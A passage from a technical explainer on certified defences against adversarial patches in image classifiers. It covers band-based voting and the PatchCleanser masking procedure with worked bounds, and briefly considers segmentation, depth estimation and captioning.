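One approach, from 2020, shows a classifier only a narrow vertical band of the image at a time and takes a vote over all the bands. For an image 224 pixels wide and bands 19 pixels wide, wrapping around at the edge, there are 224 votes. A patch m pixels wide overlaps at most m + 18 bands. In the worst case each of those votes moves from the leading class to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. The answer is therefore safe if

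lead > 2(m + 18)

For a patch 39 pixels wide, which covers 3% of the image, the lead must exceed 114 votes out of 224. Once the assumed patch is 94 pixels wide and covers about 18% of the image, even a unanimous vote isn't enough.

The guarantee depends on the patch's shape as well as its area. A strip 224 pixels wide and 7 pixels high covers 3.1% of the image but touches every band, so the guarantee for a square patch of about the same area doesn't apply to it. Each band also contains little of the picture, which limits clean accuracy, and a standard encoder usually needs further training to classify bands well.

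### Certified defence by masking

PatchCleanser, a defence from 2021, works with any image classifier, including a frozen encoder with a head. The defender chooses a set of masks such that every possible patch of the assumed size lies completely under at least one of them. The procedure is as follows:

1. Classify the image under each mask. If all the answers agree, return that answer.
2. Otherwise, take each mask whose answer differs from the majority and combine it with every mask in turn. If all the new answers match that mask's original answer, return it.
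3. If no mask passes, return the majority answer.

The system returns the right label if the classifier labels the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. One mask covers the patch entirely, and under that mask the attacked image is identical to the clean one, so the classifier labels it correctly whichever second mask is added. If all the labels in the first step agree, they must therefore be right. If they disagree, any mask that leads to a wrong label fails the second step, because adding the covering mask restores the right label. If the majority label is wrong, the covering mask's label differs from it and passes the second step, so the system returns that label instead.

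Both guarantees become harder to obtain as the assumed patch grows. The table shows this for a square patch on a 224 × 224 image, with 19-pixel bands for voting and a grid of 36 square masks for masking.

| Assumed patch area | Patch side (pixels) | Lead needed in the vote | Mask side (pixels) | Area two masks can hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 32 | over 100 | 64 | 16% |
| 3% | 39 | over 114 | 69 | 19% |
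| 5% | 50 | over 136 | 79 | 25% |
| 10% | 71 | over 178 | 96 | 37% |

PatchCleanser certifies an image only if the classifier is right wherever the masks hide parts of it. On ImageNet, it reached 83.9% clean accuracy and certified 62.1% of images against a square patch covering 2% of the image. That guarantee does not extend to a 3% patch, and assuming a larger patch, such as 10%, reduces the number of images certified. The defence also needs at least 36 passes through the network per image.

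Neither the band-based defence nor the masking defence protects against whole-image perturbations. A change of 3/255 at every pixel alters every band and every masked image, so the attacker can influence all the votes. The basic proof also fails for two separate patches, because a single mask may not cover both.

### Certification for other tasks

Segmentation allows a similar vote at each pixel. Demasked Smoothing, from 2022, hides different parts of the image, fills the gaps with a generative model and segments each completed version. The vote can keep a patch from changing the labels of pixels elsewhere in the image. Under the patch itself, the label depends on what the generative model puts in the gap. If a sticker completely hides a small road sign, no vote can recover the sign, although the system may correctly label everything around it.

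A depth estimation system could take the median of the predictions from different partial views, since it has no classes to vote for. If a patch can affect 57 of 224 predictions, it can move the median by at most 57 places in the sorted clean predictions, so the result would stay between roughly the 55th and the 170th. This bound is useful only if the clean predictions are close together, and it is hard to estimate distance from narrow strips of an image.

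Captions are harder still to certify, because two correct captions can use different words and there is no obvious way to count them as the same vote. A developer could use the masking method to certify a yes/no answer, because the answer has only two possible values. For free text, they would first have to define which changes to the output count as harmful.
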